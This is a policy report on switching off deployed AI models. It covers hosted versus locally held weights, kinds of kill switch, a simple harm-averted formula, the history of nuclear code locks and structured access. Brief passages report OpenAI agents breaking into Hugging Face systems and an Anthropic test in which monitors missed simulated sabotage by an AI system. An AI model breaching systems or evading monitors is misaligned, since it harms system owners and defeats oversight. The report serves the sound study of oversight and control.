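# Switching off deployed AI models: what remote disablement is worth when models are hosted, copied, stolen or released

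## What it means to switch off a deployed model

Remote disablement means stopping an AI model that people are already using, or cutting off one user's access to it, from a distance and without the user's cooperation. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can do this because most of their customers never receive the model. The customers send requests over a network to machines the company controls, and the company can stop answering. The company cannot disable a working copy that somebody else holds unless someone built a lock into the copy or its hardware beforehand.

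The power to switch off a deployed model became a political issue in 2026, mostly under the name "kill switch". US legislators drafted bills to require one, and in June Anthropic shut down two of its models worldwide after a government order. The term covers several quite different actions. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers were asking for kill switches without making clear who would use them or what they would shut off. How much safety a kill switch provides depends on those details, and probably even more on where the copies of the model are.

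### Weights and the machines they sit on

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Computing the model's answer to a prompt is called inference. Anyone with the weights, standard software and enough computing power can run inference without the developer's permission.

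A 2024 report by NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the two ordinary arrangements. With a hosted model, people send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program sends requests to another), without getting access to the weights. In the second arrangement, people download the weights and run the model on their own or rented computers, and the developer can neither take back access nor see what they do. Deleting the file from a popular download site helps only a little, because anyone who already has it can pass it on. Mistral AI published its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls distribution.

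A model is locally held if its weights sit on machines the provider does not control, and open release is only one way for that to happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists the options for sharing a model, from systems closed to all outsiders, through chat applications and APIs, to full downloads of weights, data and code. Its table has no row for a closed model installed on a customer's own machines, but such installations exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado, a supercomputer it had moved to a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, three nuclear weapons laboratories were to share it.

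The public cannot download o3, but the copy on Venado is held locally. Whether a developer can stop a copy like that depends on who administers the machine, what the contract allows and whether the customer's network has any connection to the company. Keeping the weights secret does not by itself let the developer switch off a local copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions that customers may run open models locally because their data must stay on particular premises or because they lack a reliable internet connection. A hospital or an army could have the same reasons for installing a closed model.

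*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The host can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. The new holder can also retrain the copy, strip out its safety behaviour, connect it to other tools and hand it on, all without the developer knowing.

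When a developer cannot switch off a model, the company whose hardware runs it may still be able to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that running an open model at scale takes specialised chips, which most actors cannot afford and which usually sit in central clusters. A cloud company can therefore cut off a customer whose model it did not build, but this depends on the model being large and the company being willing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules at the inference stage. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None was rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and the favourable ratings assume that whoever runs the model cooperates.

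### What people call a kill switch

In industry, an emergency shutdown system halts a process that seems to be causing harm, such as a refinery unit whose pressure has risen too high. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji apply this definition to AI in *AI Kill Switches* (Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, November 2026) and find that someone could intervene at many levels, from a single chip to a data centre to a blocked network address. The person with technical control at a given level may not be the model's developer. Switching off a hosted model mainly involves four actions.

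The bluntest way to switch off a deployed model is to stop all inference, so that nobody gets an answer. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that doing this locally is probably trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." As Scribner (2026) points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, a big commercial service runs across many computers, so it has no single cable. The company still controls all of those computers, however, and can stop serving the model. It would be much harder for outsiders to stop it by cutting the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do so quickly. Even a successful cut might not stop the model at once. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data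 centres running after they lost the grid.

A provider can close one account without interrupting service for anyone else. A shutdown can also be narrower than an account. Agent Kill Switch, sold by the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision), or a whole company's account. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes allowlisting, in which the provider cuts off everyone except a list of customers it trusts. Both approaches require the provider to know who its users are. The June 2026 order concerned only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality at scale and so stopped service worldwide, as *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounted.

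A provider can remove one capability while keeping the model available to all users. It might filter out anything that looks like malware or a viral genome, stop customers from retraining the model on their own data, or take away web browsing. Sometimes the capability is only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that training a model on human feedback can steer it away from dangerous answers without deleting the underlying ability, which a user may recover with the right prompt. Filters and withdrawn tools avoid this weakness because they sit outside the model, but they have others, such as users disguising requests so that a filter misses them.

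The fourth action is to return to an earlier version. This suits a fault that an update introduced, and it lets users keep access to a model. It does not help if the earlier version has the same fault, and O'Brien and colleagues foresee cases in which a developer cannot tell whether it does and has to withdraw several versions at once.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Representative Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July. Despite its title, it lists several separate actions: stopping inference, ending or suspending a user's access, disabling a capability, moving to an earlier version, and throttling, which slows the model down. None of these deletes the model's weights, which stay on the provider's disks, so the provider can restart the model and a thief can still steal the weights.

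### Switches and locks

A switch stops a system that is running. For it to work, somebody has to notice a problem, decide to act and get a signal through to the machine. A lock keeps the system off until someone with authority turns it on. The code locks on nuclear weapons are the best-known example.

For AI there are so far mainly proposals. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI safety research at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop operating if none came. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" without which a chip would not run. Both ideas blur the distinction a little, because an authority could in effect switch a chip off by withholding the next message or licence.

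A switch and a keep-alive lock differ when communication fails. If a thief copies a model onto a machine and disconnects it from the network, a switch is useless because the stop signal never arrives. A keep-alive lock still works because losing contact triggers it, provided the chip has the lock and the thief has not found a way round it. Locks also burden honest users, whose machines stop when the network goes down, and they must be in place before the copy leaves the provider's hands. According to Scribner, the Center for New American Security accepts that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attackers, and that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips.

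### Which harms a switch can reach

Switching a model off changes only what happens next, so it works best on harm that needs the model to keep running. A fraud gang that generates new messages every day can no longer produce them when the provider closes its account. A hacking campaign stops partway through if its agent has to consult a hosted model at each step. Switching off also works well when the deployed model itself is faulty. O'Brien and colleagues recall that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and that Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Both companies acted before many other products depended on the model, and O'Brien and colleagues worry that firms will hesitate longer once other products do.

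Switching off a model does not undo harm it has already done or take back information it has already given out. The limit on taking back information matters a good deal for the dangers that worry people most. *Deployment corrections* describes a hypothetical case in which a company discovers that attackers have got past its filters and that its model has been giving out, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The company removes all access, which prevents anyone else from asking the model, but anyone who saved the answer still has it. Programs that the model wrote will also still run after it is switched off.

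### A rough measure

The pieces so far fit into a simple formula. This report introduces it only to show which assumption an argument about off switches depends on, and it does not come from the literature.

share of harm averted = k × d × r × (1 − s)

Here k is the share of harmful use that runs on copies the provider can stop, d is the chance that the provider notices and acts, r is the share of the harm still to come when it acts, and s is the share of the stopped harm that resumes because users carry on with another model (substitution). The factors multiply because each applies only to what the previous ones leave. For example, acting quickly prevents no harm from a copy the provider cannot stop.

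Real values for these variables are hard to find, but there is some evidence about what raises or lowers them. For d, Scribner reports an Anthropic test that ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks ten times each. The company's monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks imitated sabotage by an AI system, so they provide little direct evidence about misuse by customers, but the result suggests that it isn't safe to assume d is close to 1 when the other side is hiding. d also depends on whether the company acts on what it notices. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown loses the company money and weakens its position against rivals.

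r depends on how quickly staff respond and on the kind of harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI introduced a rule that responders pause suspicious activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have put r near 1. When the harm comes from a single dangerous answer, r is close to 0, because the user already has the answer by the time anybody reads the log.

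The quantity s is close to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the amount a model adds to the danger already posed by existing models and other technologies. Early in 2026 they wrote that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best downloadable ones on prominent benchmarks. The substitute may also be another company's hosted model. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece from June 2026, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a simulated cyber-attack in three of ten tries and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. An attacker who was cut off from Mythos Preview but could get an OpenAI account would not have lost much.

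The numbers in the following table are invented.

| Invented case | k | d | r | s | Share of harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, few good substitutes | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| An equivalent model is free to download | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Half the harmful use moves to copies out of reach | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

Even in the first case, where the provider controls every copy, the switch averts only about a quarter of the harm. If an equivalent model can be downloaded, that share falls by a factor of eight, although the provider's control over its own model is as complete as before. Better monitoring then hardly helps, because raising d from 0.6 to a perfect 1 moves the result only from 0.03 to 0.05. The estimate for the third case is probably too high. Users whom the provider cuts off can often move to copies of the same model that it can't reach,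 so s should rise as k falls. With k at 0.5 and s at 0.9, the result is 0.015.

The formula also treats all harmful use as equally harmful, whereas the most skilled misusers may well be the first to get their own copy. It leaves out the benefit of delay too. If users take six months to find a substitute, their harm is included in s as resumed, even though defenders may have used that time to fix the weaknesses the attackers were after.

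The formula has two larger omissions, deterrence and the harm to legitimate users. Some people will not try to misuse a model if they know that the provider is watching and can cut them off, and the formula does not count the harm this prevents. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to break the applications that customers have built on a model and, in some industries, to cause deaths. A provider could raise d and r by cutting people off on weak evidence, and this would count as an improvement under the formula.

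The third is misuse of the switch. Transformer described the June 2026 shutdown as a new instrument of state power, because a government had shown it could unilaterally have a working system turned off at once. An intruder who gained control of a provider's shutdown system could also turn off the model for every hospital or power company that relied on it.

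## Code locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. It blocks the arming circuits until someone enters the right code, so a person who has the weapon but not the code cannot set it off. The United States developed these locks around 1960, when it was placing weapons with other countries' armed forces. A developer that installs an AI model on a customer's machines has a partly similar problem.

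### From a sentry to a switch

Early in 1960, after changes to American law, the US began to deploy nuclear weapons more widely in Europe, some of them on aircraft and missiles that its NATO allies operated. The warheads were supposed to stay in American custody. That December, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the weapons programme for Congress, toured the bases. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, accompanied them as scientific adviser. At a German airfield they found an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. A foreign pilot sat in the cockpit, and an 18-year-old American sentry stood on the tarmac with a carbine. When one of the visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to take off without authority, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

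Iklé (1958) had already proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He was concerned about accidents and insiders. In a later recollection, reprinted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion*, he said that one man with access to a weapon could have set it off alone.

*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) traces the hardware to accident prevention. Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, was fitting warheads with sensors that kept them from arming until they had gone through the acceleration and free fall of a real flight. These sensors could not work in demolition charges, which never fly, so Sandia engineer Don Wilkes invented a switch that responded to a set series of electrical pulses instead. Two of his colleagues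 had described Sandia's work on such components to Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. After the tour, Agnew realized that the switch could also keep an ally from using a bomb, as long as the Americans kept the pulse sequence secret.

He took an early version to a closed hearing of the committee. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), two custodians would connect a decoder to the weapon, and each would enter the two digits he knew of a four-digit code. The switch then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

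All the armed services opposed the code lock, according to Schlosser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that one device could make the weapons both safer and quicker to use, and they put readiness first. Three official committees studied the question in 1961, and Stevens says that some of them favoured no hardware because their members thought guards and procedures were enough. The services also insisted on changing Sandia's name for the device from "Prescribed Action Link" to "Permissive Action Link".

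President Kennedy had some leverage, however. He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The services eventually accepted the locks, partly because locked weapons could be scattered in a crisis, making them harder to destroy or capture, while the services still controlled their use.

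On 6 June 1962, Kennedy signed the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM-160), which committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. He chose the widest of five options, at a cost of about $23 million, with installation due to finish in August 1964.

An attached paper by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, was careful about what the locks could achieve. Wiesner listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

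1. stopping a single deranged person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirement of US control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during high tension or combat;
4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

He expected the available equipment to work well against the deranged individual and to deter troops from acting on their own. To fully achieve the fourth aim, engineers would have to develop weapons that destroyed themselves when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

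Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field, which would restore exactly the readiness and control that existed before the lock. The lock could therefore give the president a veto or be a formality, depending on who had the four-digit code.

Installation began quickly. Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead* records a request in April 1962 for a lock on the warhead of the Jupiter missile, which the US had stationed in Italy and Turkey. Sandia released the finished design five months later. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission, which suggests that the locks had not yet been installed there.

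### How the lock works

Much of the design is still secret, and much of what is publicly known comes from outsiders who pieced it together from documents. One of them, Bellovin (2004), warns in *The secret code is 00000000* that he is not a professional in the nuclear weapons field.

A Los Alamos memorandum of January 1961 describes the basic design. A small decoder sits deep inside the weapon, and a cable runs from it to a connector that the crew can reach. The decoder interrupts critical arming circuits until the crew sends the right signal through the connector. The weapon can then be armed, and the people who know the code can be on another continent.

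Later locks allow only a limited number of wrong tries, which makes the code harder to guess. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so if a lock allowed ten tries (an invented figure), someone without the code would have a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

The other way in is to bypass the lock, for instance by wiring past it. This would have been relatively easy with the first locks, so designers buried later ones deeper and in some cases enclosed the lock or the whole weapon in a protective skin. According to *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history by Feaver and Peter Stein (1987), scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a weapon that would stop functioning if anyone interfered with it, rather than on an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this was feasible. In the models that use the finished design, a bypass attempt or too many false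 codes make the weapon inoperable until the factory reassembles it.

Stein and Feaver reported a belief that even a thief with drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate such a weapon without the code. Caldwell and Zimmerman, in a 1989 study of PALs and the risk of nuclear war, quoted a weapons designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be about as complicated as taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. These are design goals and insiders' judgements, and the public has no test results to check them against.

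Stevens does describe one early test, which suggests some caution about such judgements. Sandia gave prototypes of its first switch to the National Security Agency, the US codebreaking service, where an attempt to pick the code failed after about two weeks. John Kane, an engineer in the Sandia division that had developed the switch, was not satisfied. The switch was noisy when it ran, and the engineers recognised that the sound might reveal the code. After a series of experiments, Kane worked out how to pick it. Sandia later assigned staff and outside contractors to attack its newer designs.

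Over the next two decades or so the codes got longer, and operators gained more things they could do with them.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | Blocks access to parts needed for arming; two people can each hold half the combination |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew plugs in a portable unit |
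| Category B | Four digits | For bombs; works from the cockpit; operators can check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | Six digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong tries; possibly just a late form of Category B |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes per weapon | One message can unlock a chosen group of weapons; other codes serve for training or for disabling the weapon |
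| Category F | Twelve digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

The disabling codes replaced some crude methods. In the early 1960s, custodians who expected an enemy to overrun their site were to set off explosive charges attached to the weapons' casings or, as a last resort, burn the weapons with liquid fuel.

Unlocking a weapon is a separate step from ordering its use. The codes that travel with the president prove that an order comes from the president, but they do not open the locks. The unlock codes are spread fairly widely through the chain of command, though not as far down as the officers in charge of individual weapons. The more places hold a code, the easier it is for someone to misuse it. But if only a few places held the codes, an enemy could paralyse the whole force by destroying those places. A lock loses most of its value once a war has begun and commanders have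 released the codes. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch is greater after a first limited strike, just when leaders most need to control escalation.

### Missing locks and a disputed code

No thief or ally is publicly known to have tried to break a PAL, so the historical record contains little direct evidence of how strong the locks are, though it contains more about how long the armed forces went without them.

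In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons in the region had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, describes this in *At the Abyss* (2004) without naming the countries, but they were presumably Greece and Turkey, which clashed over Cyprus that summer. The US took its bombs off both countries' alert aircraft. This was twelve years after NSAM-160 and ten years after the deadline for installing the locks. Equipping the remaining weapons took two more years, and many of them got only the simplest kind of lock. Stein and Feaver found that in 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

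The best-known story about these codes concerns Minuteman, the long-range missile that the US keeps in silos at home. NSAM-160 did not cover Minuteman, and the US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks until a feasibility report was ready. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the missiles did receive a coded lock but that Strategic Air Command, which ran them, had quietly set every code to eight zeros. According to Blair, the crews' checklist told them to make sure nobody had dialled in any other number, and real codes arrived only in 1977. The Air Force denied this to Congress in 2014, stating that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable or launch a Minuteman.

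The dispute is hard to settle from outside. Blair's account carries weight because he had first-hand experience of the procedures. The denial may also be narrower than it sounds, since the dials could have stood at zero for years without anyone enabling a missile. If Blair was right, the command had a working lock and chose to go without its protection. People usually attribute this to distrust of a complicated system. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) was a reply on a cryptography mailing list to Jon Callas, who thought "trust" was the wrong word but agreed that the episode was about putting availability first.

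The US Navy did not use PALs at sea. It had better reasons for this than the Air Force would have had. Nobody is likely to capture a submarine's missiles, no foreign troops share custody of them, and a submerged crew might not receive a code when it needed one. Launching also took several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. The Navy added a coded control to its missile submarines only in the late 1990s.

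Britain trusted its officers more. Kennedy's decision covered American weapons held by British forces, but not Britain's own. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that until 1998 Royal Air Force crews had armed their bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The Royal Navy had resisted codes, arguing that it would be insulting to suggest senior officers might disobey orders, and its submarine crews could still fire without a code from London.

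### The debate on stopping missiles after launch

A PAL cannot stop a missile after launch. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed fitting each missile with an off switch, a receiver that would destroy it in flight on receiving a coded signal. He pointed out that safety officers could already do this to missiles on test flights. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union had promised each other to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a weapon launched by accident, yet nearly twenty years later the US had no means of doing so.

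In Frankel's scheme, radar or satellites detect the launch and alert a control centre. Whoever holds the authority to launch decides whether this launch was authorised. If it wasn't, a satellite relays the destruct code, and officials tell the target country what is happening. None of this needed exotic equipment, and Frankel calculated that a satellite transmitter of about 12 watts would be enough. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead silently, but he rejected relying on this alone because the target country might retaliate unless it could see for itself that the weapon had been destroyed.

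An enemy who learned the signal could use it to destroy missiles that the president did intend to launch. Frankel had separate answers for guessing, eavesdropping and spying. If the receiver accepts n tries and there are N possible codes, a guesser succeeds with probability n/N. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion values, so 100 tries would give the enemy about one chance in 43 million. Eavesdropping would not work either, because each new destruct code would be a random number, and the military would encrypt it with another random number before sending it out.

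Spying was a harder problem than guessing, because a spy could steal the codes. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several centres and storing the codes for different groups of missiles apart, so that no single theft would disarm the country. He admitted that no principle guaranteed zero risk, and quoted McGeorge Bundy's remark that a president would want to be told there was no risk. His last safeguard was a second code that would permanently turn off the destruct receiver. Leaders could send it once they had made an irreversible decision to attack, making a stolen destruct code worthless.

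This deals well with the spy, but after the second code has gone out, nobody can call back a missile, even one launched by mistake in the middle of the war. Leaders might also launch more readily if they thought they could change their minds. Frankel saw some benefit in the extra time, about 20 minutes of flight, for checking whether a warning of attack was real. He acknowledged that a president might use it to "play chicken" but found the idea unrealistic given how leaders had behaved over the previous 40 years.

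Retired submarine commanders disliked the proposed destruct signal, mainly because it would make their weapons more complex and less reliable, but Frankel found that they disliked PALs even more. A destruct signal would at least leave the commander free to fire, and someone else would reverse the decision afterwards.

### Warheads and weights

A PAL is useful first because somebody else is holding the weapon. With AI, this is true only of locally held models, such as the copy of o3 at Los Alamos or a model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The provider of a hosted model is more like a country that keeps its bombs in its own vaults. Both can still have trouble with insiders, which is why NSAM-160 covered American units as well as allied ones, but the provider does not need a lock to stop its customers.

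An intruder who gets into a provider's shutdown system could disable its hosted models, much as Frankel's enemy with a stolen destruct code could destroy missiles. A false alarm usually does much less harm with a hosted model, because the company can restart it, while a missile destroyed in flight is lost.

Many of the weapons in NSAM-160 were already at their bases in Europe when Kennedy signed it. American custody there was thin, but the US could still fit locks to the weapons because it had people next to them. A developer may likewise be able to add a lock to a customer's copy of a model if the customer lets its engineers in. It cannot do so for a stolen copy or for the copies of an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

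A PAL also starts out locked, whereas model weights normally arrive ready to run. Developers could change this by shipping encrypted weights or relying on chips that need a licence, but the lock would interfere with normal use more than a PAL does. A warhead can deter an attack while locked for its entire service life, but a model is useful only when unlocked and may have to stay that way all the time. The Joint Chiefs' worry about readiness therefore applies more strongly to AI than it did to nuclear weapons. A faulty PAL might go unnoticed for years, while a faulty lock on a hospital's model would disrupt work the same day. Administrators under that pressure would be tempted to do roughly what Blair accused Strategic Air Command of doing, perhaps by setting the licence to renew itself without any check.

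The comparison is weakest on copying. A limit on wrong tries protects a warhead because the thief has only one, and each mistake brings him closer to losing it. A thief with an encrypted file can copy it before his first guess and use a fresh copy whenever one locks up. A computer that tests a billion codes a second would break a twelve-digit code, the longest in the table, in less than 17 minutes. A longer key easily fixes this particular weakness. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and the same computer would need about 10²² years to try them all. Strongly encrypted weights are in one respect even safer than a locked warhead, because they are worthless without the key, while a thief who can't detonate a warhead still has its plutonium.

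But encryption protects the weights only until a machine decrypts them to run the model. Someone who defeats the lock on a warhead gets one usable weapon, whereas someone who extracts the decrypted weights can copy them without limit and give them to anyone. After a leak, the US could change the codes on its remaining weapons. A developer could change its keys too, but this would not disable copies that no longer need a key. In the formula for harm averted, a good lock raises k, the share of harmful use that occurs on copies the provider can stop. A single failure could lower k again, and it would keep falling as the unlocked copies spread.

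## Structured access, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A developer that hosts its own model can set conditions on how people use it and change them later, a practice called structured access. Such a developer does not need anything like a PAL. OpenAI adopted structured access in 2020, a year after it had tried a different kind of caution with GPT-2 and ended up publishing the weights.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

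In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that the company would initially publish only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other researchers could build a similar model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would gain time to discuss the consequences.

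In May OpenAI described its plan as "staged release". It would publish four versions of GPT-2 in order of size, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and finally 1.5 billion weights. It would study what people did with each, while selected partners examined the biggest ones in private. When the third came out in August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It intended to release the full model within months unless its partners' findings, or misuse of the third version, changed its mind. OpenAI could withhold the next version, but it had no way to recall the ones it had already published.

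OpenAI released the full GPT-2 weights on 5 November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, so the last step seemed to add little danger. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI's own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also couldn't see what people did with downloaded copies, so the lack of evidence of misuse was less reassuring than it would have been for a hosted model.

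OpenAI made the opposite choice for GPT-3, a much more capable model. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: the company needed revenue, most smaller businesses could not afford to run the model themselves, and an API let the company respond to misuse, whereas access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Because the commercial and safety reasons favoured the same decision, it is hard to tell how much safety counted.

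At first, OpenAI gave only approved customers access to GPT-3. Before a customer could launch a product built on the model, OpenAI reviewed how open-ended and risky the product was and who would use it. The company said it would end access for uses such as harassment, spam and astroturfing (faking a grass-roots campaign). Because OpenAI ran the model itself, it could observe misuse, and after about two years it reported that misuse had often taken different forms from the ones it had feared most.

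Restricted access made it harder for outside researchers to study the models. The digital-rights group EFF had already complained in 2019 that OpenAI let a few journalists try the full GPT-2 while keeping it from the public. Once GPT-2's weights were out, anyone could study it, but researchers who wanted to use GPT-3 had to ask OpenAI. The company set up an academic access programme, which had tens of thousands of applicants and started with what OpenAI called a very limited number of researchers.

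### Shevlane's argument

Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, gave the practice its name and a theory in *Structured Access* (2022). A model's weights, he observed, are both information that people can copy and a tool they can use. A developer that only decides which information to publish can't enable just the good uses, because anyone with enough information to run the model can use it for any purpose.

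Shevlane's example was DialoGPT, a chatbot from researchers at Microsoft. They worried about its offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate any text or found a substitute for the missing code online and had a fully working model. He put GPT-2 in the same category, "selective disclosure", because its smaller versions were worse at everything, not only at the dangerous things.

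Structured access lets people use a model but withholds the information needed to rebuild it. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For instance, a developer that wants to prevent its model from being used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet users and turn away anyone planning to diagnose patients. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version.

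Both are much easier with a hosted model, because the provider can monitor and limit use and later reverse its decisions. Shevlane thought licence keys or encrypted weights might achieve some of this on a customer's own hardware, but he called it "an uphill struggle". The developer still couldn't monitor use directly.

One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies that run the models. Shevlane replied that publishing the weights does not really distribute that power, because each person can then use the model as they like but has no say in how others use it. Giving people that say requires rules set by a government or some other collective body, which are easier to enforce while somebody still controls access. He also doubted that weaker groups gain most from open technology, since the power to arrest people would still belong to the police even if handcuffs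 were on sale everywhere.

This reply shows that structured access is compatible with public control, but it does not create any public control. A small firm that a provider turns away gains nothing from the fact that a regulator could, in principle, have made the decision.

Shevlane suggested that researchers could send the developer a program for analysing the model's inner workings. The developer would run it on the weights and return the results. Approved researchers might also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. In both cases, the developer would decide who could examine its product, unless an outside body took over that decision, as Shevlane also proposed.

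### Preparing to withdraw a model

O'Brien and colleagues planned how a provider could use its powers in an emergency. They grouped the responses, which they call deployment corrections, into five kinds: restricting users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting capabilities, prohibiting certain uses, and shutdown. A company can combine them. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and a company could promise not to bring the model back until an independent reviewer agrees.

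In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists discover that someone is using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company lets honest customers keep using the model but brings back the old limit for everyone except those it had already listed as exempt, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits.

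Much of their advice concerns what to do before an incident. Providers' contracts with safety-critical customers should require an agreed fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators. Companies should also decide what will trigger a response. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, the company might keep the model available to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation. Some responses, such as blocking a dangerous answer, have to be automatic. For others, O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker on the production line can pull to halt it.

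Providers should be more willing to shut down a model when users such as hospitals have a fallback. They would then act more often and sooner, which would raise both d and r in the formula for harm averted. But O'Brien and colleagues warn that for some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role from the start may be safer than relying on a fallback.

Lists of trusted customers are also vulnerable, because attackers might break into the customers' accounts. In the airborne-rabies scenario, the company considers keeping its trusted customers connected but decides against it for this reason.

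### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company would give access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long and wanted defenders to have a head start.

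By 2 June, when Anthropic published *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had used their head start to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws, and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

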